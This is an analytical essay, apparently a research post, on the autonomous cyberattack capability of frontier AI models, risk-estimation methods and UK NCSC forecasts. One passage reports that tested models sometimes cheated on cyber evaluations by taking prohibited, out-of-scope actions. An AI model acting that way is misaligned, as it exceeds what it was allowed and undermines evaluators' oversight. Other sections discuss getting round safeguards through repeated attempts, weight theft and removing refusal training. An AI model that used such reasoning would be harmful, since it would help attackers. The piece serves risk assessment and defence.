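A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but AISI describes their starting position as effectively assumed compromise, where an intruder already has a foothold. Professional testers often start this way on purpose, to save time and see how far an intruder could get.

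Gaining a foothold costs a real attacker money and can fail. The attacker might have to deceive an employee, find a flaw in an internet-facing system or buy access from another criminal. If the attacker gained a foothold 20 per cent of the time and the model always succeeded afterwards, the whole attack would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The error therefore lowered the deployment cost and may also have raised the success rate, though by an unknown amount. AISI plans to separate gaining a foothold from the rest of the attack in the next version of the range, which will have one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

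The episode also shows that a range can contain routes its designers don't know about, and that models tend to use them. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations by taking prohibited or out-of-scope actions to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests. Cheating makes a score harder to interpret, but it matters less to an attacker because an attacker has no such rules to enforce.

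Two smaller features of Zero Energy probably made success easier. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models had no internet access, which probably made success harder because they couldn't look up documentation or download tools.

The network had no real users, so the models couldn't trick anyone into letting them in. It also had no cloud services, and Zorz quotes AISI as saying that a fully on-premises network, run entirely on the company's own machines, "is unusual today". It was smaller than most corporate networks. A larger network offers more ways in, but it also gives the models more to search and misunderstand. The result therefore isn't an estimate of how often the models would succeed against ordinary companies, even those without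 a security team.

The test also had a narrow objective, since it ended when the model gained administrative control of the research systems. That control would let an attacker do a great deal, but the model didn't have to decide which documents were valuable, remove them unnoticed or extort a payment. People made most such decisions in the GTG-1002 campaign.

### How far the result supports autonomous operation

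Within these limits, Zero Energy is unusually strong evidence of autonomous operation. The person set a goal, and the model planned, acted and corrected errors for 15 hours at a time. By contrast, the operators of GTG-1002 had to approve each move to the next stage, and Yu and colleagues' testers intervened often. Singer and colleagues' models needed a specialist tool layer on networks with known vulnerabilities. The Astra models built some of the tools they lacked, so they also did some of the engineering that people used to do.

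In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and mobile systems, which suggests that this ability extends beyond simulations. Irregular is disclosing the vulnerabilities to the organisations responsible. Finding a flaw in one product is a different task from crossing a whole network, but together the two results make it unlikely that the models succeeded only because of a quirk of AISI's range.

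OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own risk scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, "with the right tools and access", GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many strongly defended systems and work out new attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. AISI considers its results consistent with that rating. They show that the models can devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

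AISI did not measure uplift, or how much the models could help a human attacker. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain was from no successes to complete success. Compared with a team of expert intruders using ordinary tools, the gain in success rate could be much smaller, but the cost savings could still be large. A novice would gain the most if the model needed only a goal, but would also have to obtain an unrestricted model, a foothold in the target network and somewhere to run the attack, all of which AISI supplied.

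### Safeguards and restricted access

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect public use. Disabling them was sensible for measuring what the models can do, but it means the $168 was the price of running a product that most attackers can't buy. It also lowered the deployment cost and raised the success rate, since a model that refuses an essential step may never finish.

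OpenAI restricts the public versions in several ways. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk and monitors those accounts more closely. Only approved security users can access a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra, through a programme called Daybreak, where monitoring still applies.

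Refusal rates can be used to estimate a rough cost per answer. If attempts were independent, a user would meet about 1.4 refusals for each answer at a refusal rate of 59 per cent and about 11 at 91.5 per cent. If the developer closed an account after every five refusals and a replacement cost $100, each answer would cost about $29 in lost accounts with the older model and $215 with the newer one, which is more than the computing bill for a typical Zero Energy run. Real attempts aren't independent, and the true cost would vary a great deal with skill, because a skilled attacker may learn from refusals while a novice may repeat the same mistake.

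The restrictions also scale differently as an attacker takes on more targets. Vetting is mostly a one-off obstacle, since an attacker who deceives the vetters can carry out many attacks before anyone notices. Refusals can slow every attack. Monitoring hinders large operations more than small ones, because each additional target gives the developer more activity to recognise. A criminal attacking hundreds of companies may therefore be easier to catch than one who asks a few questions about a single target.

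States can pay more to avoid these restrictions. Some might try to steal a model's weights, a threat that Nevo and colleagues studied in detail, and run the model without the developer's supervision. Governments also restrict access. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, notes that in June the US government ordered Anthropic under export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos.

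A developer that blocks more misuse will usually block some legitimate work too, including work by defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, ran into the guardrails of American models while analysing an attack on itself, and turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Vetted access is meant to reduce this problem, but a company that has just discovered an intruder may not have time to apply.

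### How long restrictions delay attackers

An open-weight model removes most of these obstacles. Its developer can't monitor private copies, close an account or withdraw the model, and people with the weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Restrictions on closed models therefore limit access to a capability only until an open-weight model reaches the same level.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI compared the models on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and separately on its ranges.

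| | Closest closed model on the short tasks | Result on The Last Ones | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

The same run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The open-weight models seem to have been further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, which would favour restricted models for the most demanding operations. But AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the knowledge to complete a step or because it lost track of a long plan. If it lost track, a better scaffold might keep the model on track and narrow the gap.

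Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a similar lag for GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai, using an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. Individual models can do worse, however. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found in July that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was significantly weaker than the newest closed models.

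Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held, while the capability available to everyone has risen. According to Martin, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed one small corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for Mythos 5. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These differences are too small to show that Kimi is better, but they are good evidence that the two are close. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

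AISI put the cost of each successful attack by Kimi at about $42. If that figure covers only the successful runs and the failed ones cost about as much, a success rate of 3 in 10 raises the cost per success to about $140, not far below GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 on a much harder network. A cheap open-weight model can therefore lose much of its price advantage when it fails often, though it may still appeal to an attacker who can't get access to the stronger model. Kimi refused none of AISI's cyber tasks, and the testers didn't have to modify it.

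OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If open-weight models follow 4 to 7 months later, comparable ones would appear roughly between January and June 2027. The NCSC also expects them in 2027. This estimate could be wrong if the latest advances are unusually hard to copy, and attackers would need time after a model's release to get it working.

They would need suitable hardware, software to run the model, a scaffold and someone to maintain the system. Most attackers would have to rent data-centre machines or pay a company that hosts the model. A hosting company may keep records and close accounts, which brings back some of the risk the attacker wanted to avoid. The prices in the table are those the models' developers advertise for their own hosted services, so an attacker can't assume that private use would cost $1.19 a run.

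Private hosting costs less per attack when the machine is heavily used. Suppose a rented machine costs $25 an hour and an attack takes 15 hours. An attack running alone costs $375, more than twice GPT-6.2 Astra's median bill. If the machine can run 20 attacks at once without slowing down, each costs about $19. A group with one target might gain little from running its own model except freedom from monitoring, while a group with hundreds of targets could gain both secrecy and a lower price.

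## Two methods for turning test scores into estimates of risk

AISI measured what GPT-6.2 Astra can do and what its runs cost, but an estimate of risk must also account for how many attackers adopt such a model and how their victims respond. In 2025, two research teams published methods for estimating risk from test scores. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the stages of an attack whose cost AI could reduce most. Murray and colleagues estimated the annual damage in dollars.

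### DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues started with a catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had compiled from more than 20 countries. Attackers had sought help at every stage, including researching organisations and published vulnerabilities, inventing company profiles, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive and finding sensitive documents in large collections of data.

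The catalogue is good evidence of what attackers want from AI. But it records attempts, so it can't show how much the AI helped. Google would also have had trouble detecting attackers who ran open-weight models on their own machines.

The team combined the catalogue with incident databases and expert advice to choose seven typical attacks, favouring those that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. They are phishing, malware, denial of service (overloading a system until it stops working), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting communication between two parties), SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input fields), cross-site scripting (planting code that runs in other visitors' browsers) and zero-day attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues compare this set to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. Evaluators would track how AI changes the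 cost of each attack and update the basket as attackers change their methods.

They then looked for the bottlenecks in each attack, where defenders also have the best chance to stop it. Speeding up any other stage changes little. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work: 70 to find a usable vulnerability, 20 to move through the network, 8 to collect the data and 2 to write the email that starts the attack. A model that writes the email ten times as fast saves 1.8 hours, so a group with 1,000 hours available could carry out 10.2 attacks instead of 10. A model that finds the vulnerability ten times as fast saves 63 hours, and the same group could carry out 27.

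If a stage accounts for a share *s* of the total cost and AI divides that stage's cost by *k*, the new total is the old total multiplied by (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*). Even if the email cost nothing, this group would save only 2 per cent of its total cost. The number of phishing attacks has stayed fairly level since ChatGPT's release, which fits this reasoning.

Speeding up one stage can also make another the bottleneck. Once the search for a vulnerability takes 7 hours, moving through the network takes 20 of the attack's 37 hours, which is more than half. Another tenfold improvement in the search would save only 6.3 hours. Defenders can use the same calculation. If better security inside the network added 30 hours to the time needed to move through it, the group could carry out 15 attacks instead of 27.

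The published analysis is much less precise than this example. For each attack type, the appendix lists three to five bottlenecks but doesn't rank them or estimate how much time or money each one takes. For phishing, the bottlenecks are researching the target, preparing the malicious file or link, and delivering it. These steps are most of the work before the victim clicks, so a defender would still have to decide which one matters most.

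### Results from the 50 challenges

Rodriguez and colleagues worked with outside organisations to write 50 new challenges, so that a model couldn't have seen the answers in training. Some required the model to exploit a flaw in a single system, some to complete a task without setting off detection software, and some to reach a goal across several connected computers. The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and allowed it 30 commands per attempt.

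The model solved 12 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. However, the paper's list of solved challenges includes one rated as hard. Across repeated attempts, the model succeeded 209 times out of 1,270, or 16 per cent.

| Skill | Where it mainly matters | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security, such as avoiding detection | Installation, command and control | 40% |
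| Malware development | Weaponization | 30% |
| Information gathering | Reconnaissance | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Exploitation | 6% |

These results are out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't carry out a whole attack or significantly assist a high-impact one, but GPT-6 Astra has since found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The percentages were also imprecise. The exact figure for exploitation was 6.25 per cent, which is what 1 success in 16 would give, so one more success could have doubled it.

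Because the model scored highly on avoiding detection, the team argued that evaluators had paid too little attention to this skill. They thought the model did well because these tasks needed fewer error-free steps in a row. But it also had help that an intruder usually lacks. It completed one search task in 50 per cent of attempts when it could see how the detection software worked, and in 5 per cent when it couldn't.

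Attackers want this kind of help. Defence evasion was the largest category in the misuse data that Guru and colleagues published in 2026, and 84.4 per cent of the banned accounts had used Claude for some form of it. But like Google's catalogue, these data mainly record what attackers asked for.

The framework was originally meant to measure cost directly, for instance by comparing how long a task takes with and without AI, and to combine the savings into a "cost differential score". The published results are mostly success rates, which don't measure how much work a model would save an attacker.

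### Nine scenarios with a dollar figure

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues went on to estimate harm. They started with DeepMind's seven attack types but found that these didn't describe whole attacks, since phishing, for example, is only one step. Instead, they combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept nine combinations. They took the attacker levels from Nevo and colleagues, whose scale runs from OC1 (amateur) to OC5 (top state operation).

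| Scenario | Attacker | Typical target | Estimated risk with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | OC1 | Small or medium company | Higher |
| Data theft with purchased passwords | OC2 | Clinic, law firm or school | Higher |
| Stealing passwords for resale | OC2 | Small or medium company | Higher |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Bank or retailer | Higher |
| Ransomware | OC3 | Small or medium company | Higher |
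| Ransomware | OC3 | Large company | Lower |
| Sabotage | OC4 | Regional electricity company | Higher |
| Sabotage | OC4 | Major electricity company | Higher |
| Espionage | OC5 | Defence contractor | Lower |

The team included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The increases in seven of the nine scenarios therefore don't mean that AI raises the risk of about three quarters of all cyberattacks.

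A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method. Modellers choose scenarios, break each one into factors and estimate what the risk would be without AI. They then choose indicators of AI ability, such as test scores. Experts estimate how an AI of a given ability would change each factor, and the modellers combine these estimates.

The fullest example is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, 10 gangs of about 10 people each carry out such attacks. Each gang makes 200 attempts a year, 6.4 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these figures gives a total harm of $102 million a year. The attackers earn far less than that, because ransom makes up only about a fifth of the cost and recovery makes up the rest.

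The 6.4 per cent overall success rate is itself the product of the chances of success at each step of the attack. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, and the attacker has to succeed at all of them. The team put the chance of gaining access at 60 per cent, of getting malicious code to run at 50 per cent and of moving through the network at 65 per cent. Other steps are easier, such as collecting the victim's data, at 90 per cent. Bottlenecks therefore matter in this model too, and their effect can be calculated. Raising the chance of running the code from 50 to 75 per cent would lift the overall success rate from 6.4 to 9.6 per cent, while making data collection certain would lift it only to 7.1 per cent.

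Even the baseline is very uncertain. To get 10 gangs, the team started with an assumed total of about 700 affiliates, which are groups that carry out attacks with rented ransomware. They assumed that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size, 80 of those target suitable companies, 32 of those both steal and encrypt data, and 10 of those get in by exploiting a vulnerability. Their plausible range of 1 to 40 gangs would by itself put the annual damage anywhere from $10 million to about $410 million.

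### From a test score to a distribution of losses

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks as indicators: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, Zhang and colleagues' set of real vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts questions such as how likely a ransomware gang would be to gain access if it had an AI that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking.

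The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then revised them. A single scenario required 50 such answers from each expert, so the team used human experts only for ransomware against smaller companies.

To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five kinds of specialist, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert reviewed the simulated answers for implausible values.

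The team combined the experts' answers by Monte Carlo simulation. In each of 100,000 rounds, a program picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. The results show how widely the possible losses vary, which a single multiplication of best guesses would not.

They ran each model for two levels of AI capability. The lower level represented the best systems of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks it attempted and the best agent found 12.5 per cent of the flaws in BountyBench. The higher level represented an AI that could reliably solve all the tasks in both benchmarks.

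### What the models estimated

With the AI of October 2025, estimated risk increased most for phishing. The simulated experts said this was because AI could already research victims and write personalised emails. No single factor drove the increases across the scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. The simulated experts said that more attempts would attract the police and require more infrastructure. Estimated risk was significantly higher still at the more advanced level of AI.

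Murray and colleagues also tested whether AI would let attackers move on to larger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For sabotage of electricity companies, the number of attackers grew more for large targets, but the number of successful attacks grew more for small ones.

The two decreases probably reflect how the simulated experts answered more than they reflect AI's effect. The simulated experts expected current AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, and often left out its extreme values. Suppose the baseline is a 90 per cent chance of $1 million in damage and a 10 per cent chance of $100 million, for an average of $10.9 million. An expert who thinks AI will double the usual damage, but overlooks the $100 million case, will answer $2 million. The average falls by more than four fifths, although the expert meant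 to report an increase. The GTG-1002 campaign, in which AI apparently saved a state group a great deal of labour, is another reason to doubt that AI makes skilled spies less effective.

For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' answers produced these annual losses:

| | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
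| AI that solves all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The high estimate in the first row is about 200 times the low one, and the ranges in the two rows overlap almost completely. The $103 million isn't comparable to the $102 million baseline, because it comes from the simulation and the baseline comes from one simple multiplication. Their similarity therefore doesn't mean that AI made no difference.

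The human experts expected much larger increases for the same scenario, in some cases more than ten times as large. Human and simulated experts mostly agreed about the chance of success at each step, differing by less than 6 per cent on average. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage, where the simulated estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, but if the human experts are, and the simulated estimates were similarly low elsewhere, the results for the other eight scenarios are too low.

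Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the models more useful for comparing risks and finding where experts disagree.

### How deployment cost changes the total

An invented example shows how much adoption can matter. Suppose 100 actors each make 10 attempts a year and 20 per cent of attempts succeed, producing 200 successful attacks. If a better model raises the success rate to 40 per cent, the same number of attempts produces 400. If lower deployment cost also triples the number of actors, and the new actors succeed at the same rate, the total is 1,200.

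A capability test could help predict the doubling, but not the tripling. If a successful attack earns $5,000 and 40 per cent of attempts succeed, an attempt brings in $2,000 on average. A newcomer who has to hire someone to build a scaffold spends $2,500 per attempt, and so loses an average of $500. With a ready-made agent, the newcomer spends $1,500 and makes an average of $500. The attack has become profitable even though the model and its test score haven't changed. A small fall in cost can therefore bring in many attackers at once if it takes them past break-even.

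More attackers don't always cause more harm. If the actors can exploit only 200 victims, and each victim suffers one successful attack, there will still be only 200 successful attacks. Those attacks bring in $1 million, but 3,000 attempts at $1,500 each cost $4.5 million. Most newcomers would lose money, and many would presumably give up. Harm could still rise if attackers returned to the same victims, did more damage each time, or used the model to break into companies that had been too well defended. If the pool grew to 500 victims, the number of successful attacks could rise to 500.

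How soon such a limit matters depends on the kind of attack. Murray and colleagues see no shortage of small companies with unpatched systems, so ransomware gangs are unlikely to run out of targets soon. Far fewer contractors design advanced missiles, so attackers who target them could reach the limit sooner.

### Guesses about adoption

Nobody has data that link a benchmark score to the number of people who will commit a crime, so both methods depend on judgement at this point. DeepMind's team had to judge in advance which attacks would benefit most from AI. In the risk models, the experts' estimates of quantities varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. The experts also disagreed more about the number of attackers and similar quantities when the hypothetical AI was more capable.

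The experts' discussion shows why. Some argued that the main obstacle for a would-be ransomware affiliate isn't technical. LockBit, once the leading ransomware service, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin, and AI doesn't remove that cost. Others thought newcomers could use ransomware code that is already public instead of joining an established service. Some replied that victims may not take a threat from an unknown gang seriously. The experts also disagreed about whether existing gangs would use the time AI saved them to attack more companies, since each attack adds to the risk of arrest.

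Benchmark scores can't settle these questions. Interviews with offenders, or records of how many new groups appear after an agent becomes easy to use, would be more informative.

### Benchmarks that no longer fit

Some links between the benchmarks and the risk factors are weak. Murray and colleagues had no good indicator for ransom negotiations, so they used Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well the attacker can encrypt files. They acknowledge that neither benchmark is ideal for ransom negotiations or lateral movement.

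They also had to simplify what current AI could do. The best agent on BountyBench had solved the tasks that they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. Their method treated this agent as an AI that could solve the 14 easiest tasks and no others. It therefore counted easy tasks that the agent had failed as solved, and left out the hard ones that it had solved.

The team chose the benchmarks partly because models hadn't yet come close to solving them, but in Kassianik and colleagues' 2026 tests, the best model solved 94 per cent of Cybench's challenges. Once a model solves nearly every challenge, further progress can't raise its score much, so the estimated risk levels off even if the real risk keeps rising.

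Progress was also faster than people expected. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple them in a year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which would increase them nearly sixfold in a year. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace.

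The risk modellers accept much of this criticism. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, their summary on the forum LessWrong, they said that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of their approach. They said in 2026 that they were adding other indicators, including cyber ranges, records of model behaviour during tests, and reports of real incidents. Until they publish new estimates, their figures reflect AI as of October 2025.

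### Defenders who respond

The risk models hold defences constant. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, but they would like later versions to include defensive measures. The assumption could greatly affect the estimates. If companies in the invented example responded by patching faster, and the success rate fell from 40 to 10 per cent, the 300 actors would achieve 300 successes instead of 1,200.

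DeepMind's framework handles this better because it treats a defence as a cost to the attacker at a particular stage of the attack. Some of its challenges also included detection software, but its solve rates don't measure how a company would change its defences after the first attacks.

The risk models also assume that no safeguards limit attackers' use of the AI. The team defends this by pointing out that determined attackers could still get round safeguards, but suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. Leaving out this factor probably overstates the risk from the most capable closed models of late 2026, which have stricter safeguards. The omission matters less for open-weight models.

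On LessWrong, a commenter named Fabien argued that estimating each factor separately misses how attackers and defenders would react. He said that attacks could multiply if they became very profitable, and that defenders would spend more if losses rose. He thought it would be more accurate to describe a new AI model to experts and ask them directly how much damage it would cause, because they would take such reactions into account.

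The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. Two people who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, and separate questions show where they disagree. A single total also wouldn't show which step a defender should make harder. The team agreed that the biggest drawback of their models was probably that they are static, and that treating the factors as independent was a limitation. They could link the factors mathematically, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and bad estimates might make the results worse.

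I think Fabien is right that multiplying separate estimates is a poor way to forecast annual damage, because the number of attackers, their success rate and the spending on defence clearly affect one another. I also agree with the team that it works better for finding out which assumption matters most. The team hopes to check the two approaches against each other, but hasn't had the time or the money to pay enough experts.

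Multiplication also fails for new kinds of attack. If nobody currently attempts an attack, its baseline is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. Guru and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their score for banned accounts by adding its parts instead of multiplying them. An account that has produced working malware can therefore get a high score even if it has no known victim. The score helps a developer decide which accounts to investigate first, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

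### The comparison with nuclear safety

The modellers justify publishing such uncertain numbers by pointing to the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Critics attacked the study's estimates, and the commission partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island, also in 1979, began with such minor events. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that explicit numbers also let critics challenge particular assumptions, which a label such as "high risk" doesn't.

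The argument for explicit assumptions is convincing. For example, anyone who thinks there are 30 ransomware gangs rather than 10 can change the number and see the result. The comparison with engineering is weaker as a reason to expect accurate forecasts. Engineers can count how often a type of valve fails, and valves don't adapt to defeat safety measures the way attackers do.

Forecasters could still check some of the estimates against events. Successful ransomware attacks would be the easiest to check, because gangs list many of their victims on their own websites. Failed attempts would be much harder to count, since attackers rarely report them and victims may never notice.

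## The UK cyber agency's assessment and the figures on real attacks

Murray and colleagues asked experts how AI would change the number of attacks because nobody had data on it. Intelligence agencies also forecast by judgement, but they see classified reports of attacks, and some have published forecasts for long enough that outsiders can check them. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in autumn 2026, looks ahead to 2028 and draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. Outsiders can't examine the classified intelligence, so the agency's forecasting record since 2024 is one of the few ways to judge how far to trust the assessment.

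### What the agency expects by 2028

The agency also gave forecasts to 2028 in its annual review, released on 3 November 2026. Its assessments use a government scale on which "unlikely" means a chance of about 25 to 35 per cent, "likely" 55 to 75 per cent, "highly likely" 80 to 90 per cent and "almost certain" at least 95 per cent. The review presumably uses the same scale.

*NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. The agency considers China the state best placed to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, and thinks it highly likely that China intends to. China, Russia and Iran have repeatedly denied such accusations, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). The forecast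 about routine use is cautious, since Anthropic had already reported suspected Chinese and Russian state operations that relied on Claude.

For ransomware, which is mostly the work of criminals, the agency thinks it highly likely (an 80 to 90 per cent chance) that an attack on critical infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware by 2028. If such attacks occur independently, that probability implies an average of about 1.6 to 2.3 over the whole period. A single attack could fulfil the forecast, even if it did little damage, and the AI might not have to do much. LameHug, which used a model to write a few routine commands, would arguably count as AI-powered.

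The clearest evidence on less skilled attackers comes from the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a 24 November blog post about agent frameworks that security testers built and attackers have adopted. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found these frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. The NCSC attributed the lower costs largely to the frameworks being widely available, along with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. But the agents ran tools that a typical attacker already had, against familiar weaknesses.

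That comparison uses the typical attacker as its baseline. A novice who has the same tools but can't operate them may gain considerably more. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent framework, so its users aren't all beginners.

The agency expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. Richard Horne, its chief executive, warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He similarly attributed the danger to old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit at scale, rather than to new methods of attack. "A real prospect" isn't a term on the probability scale, so nobody will be able to judge the warning's calibration.

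### Which earlier forecasts held

The agency has been right about the direction of change but seems to have underestimated its speed.

| Forecast | Stated likelihood | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Serious attacks did great damage, but nobody has measured AI's share |
| May 2025: AI will make parts of intrusions more effective and efficient | Almost certain | Held |
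| May 2025: fully automated, advanced attacks will happen by 2027 | Unlikely | Still standing for real attacks, but models have done it in a test |
| June 2026: attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 | Likely | Already under way, though on an unknown scale |

The 2024 forecast is the hardest to check because the NCSC predicted that AI would cause an increase in attacks, and a rise alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Attacks in 2025 were expensive, and HSToday puts the cost to the retailer Marks & Spencer and its insurers at more than £300 million. But according to the same article, the agency's 2025 review found attackers using AI to improve existing tactics, and much of that damage might have happened without AI.

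In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected skilled people to remain involved in advanced attacks. That forecast fits GTG-1002, whose operators still approved the important steps. The Zero Energy results have since weakened the technical reason for it, because GPT-6.2 Astra got through a hardened network without human guidance. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real systems by themselves during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most of these intrusions were not advanced and relied on basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials.

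Tech Monitor reports that in May 2025 the agency also forecast that the already short time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation would shrink further. The agency then described that time in days. On 1 December 2026 it asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". This precaution indicates how fast the agency thinks attackers could now move, but doesn't measure how fast they do.

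The NCSC also predicted a growing divide between organisations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that fall behind. The 2026 review is consistent with this prediction. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that even state-linked hacks often exploited flaws that victims had not yet patched, though a patch was available.

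The June 2026 forecast, which appears in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, was soon out of date. Five months later, the agency reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks on familiar weaknesses. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, had predicted the timing more accurately, warning in a joint statement on 22 June that the change would take months rather than years. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) adds that the alliance had already seen AI make intrusions more efficient.

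### Why older risk assessments need another look

On 1 December, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the post's main points. The agency thinks risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably now out of date, and that organisations may have to review risks they had accepted.

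Suppose a company kept an old server in 2025 because replacing it would cost £50,000 a year, more than the £20,000 a year it expected to lose from a breach. It had put the annual chance of a £2 million breach at 1 per cent, because few attackers had the skill to exploit the server. If cheap agents raise that chance to 4 per cent, the expected loss becomes £80,000 a year and the replacement is worth paying for, even though the server and the damage from a breach are unchanged. The company had been relying on the attacker's deployment cost, probably without listing it as a defence.

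The agency warned against reading the test results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. It said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some proportion of British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards. "Likely" would mean a probability of at least 55 per cent on the official scale, while "possible" could mean almost any probability, so the agency seems unsure how to rate the risk. It also expected such attacks to be detectable, though detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

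### What a steady share of more vulnerabilities means

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports figures from VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks software flaws. More than 100,000 vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent.

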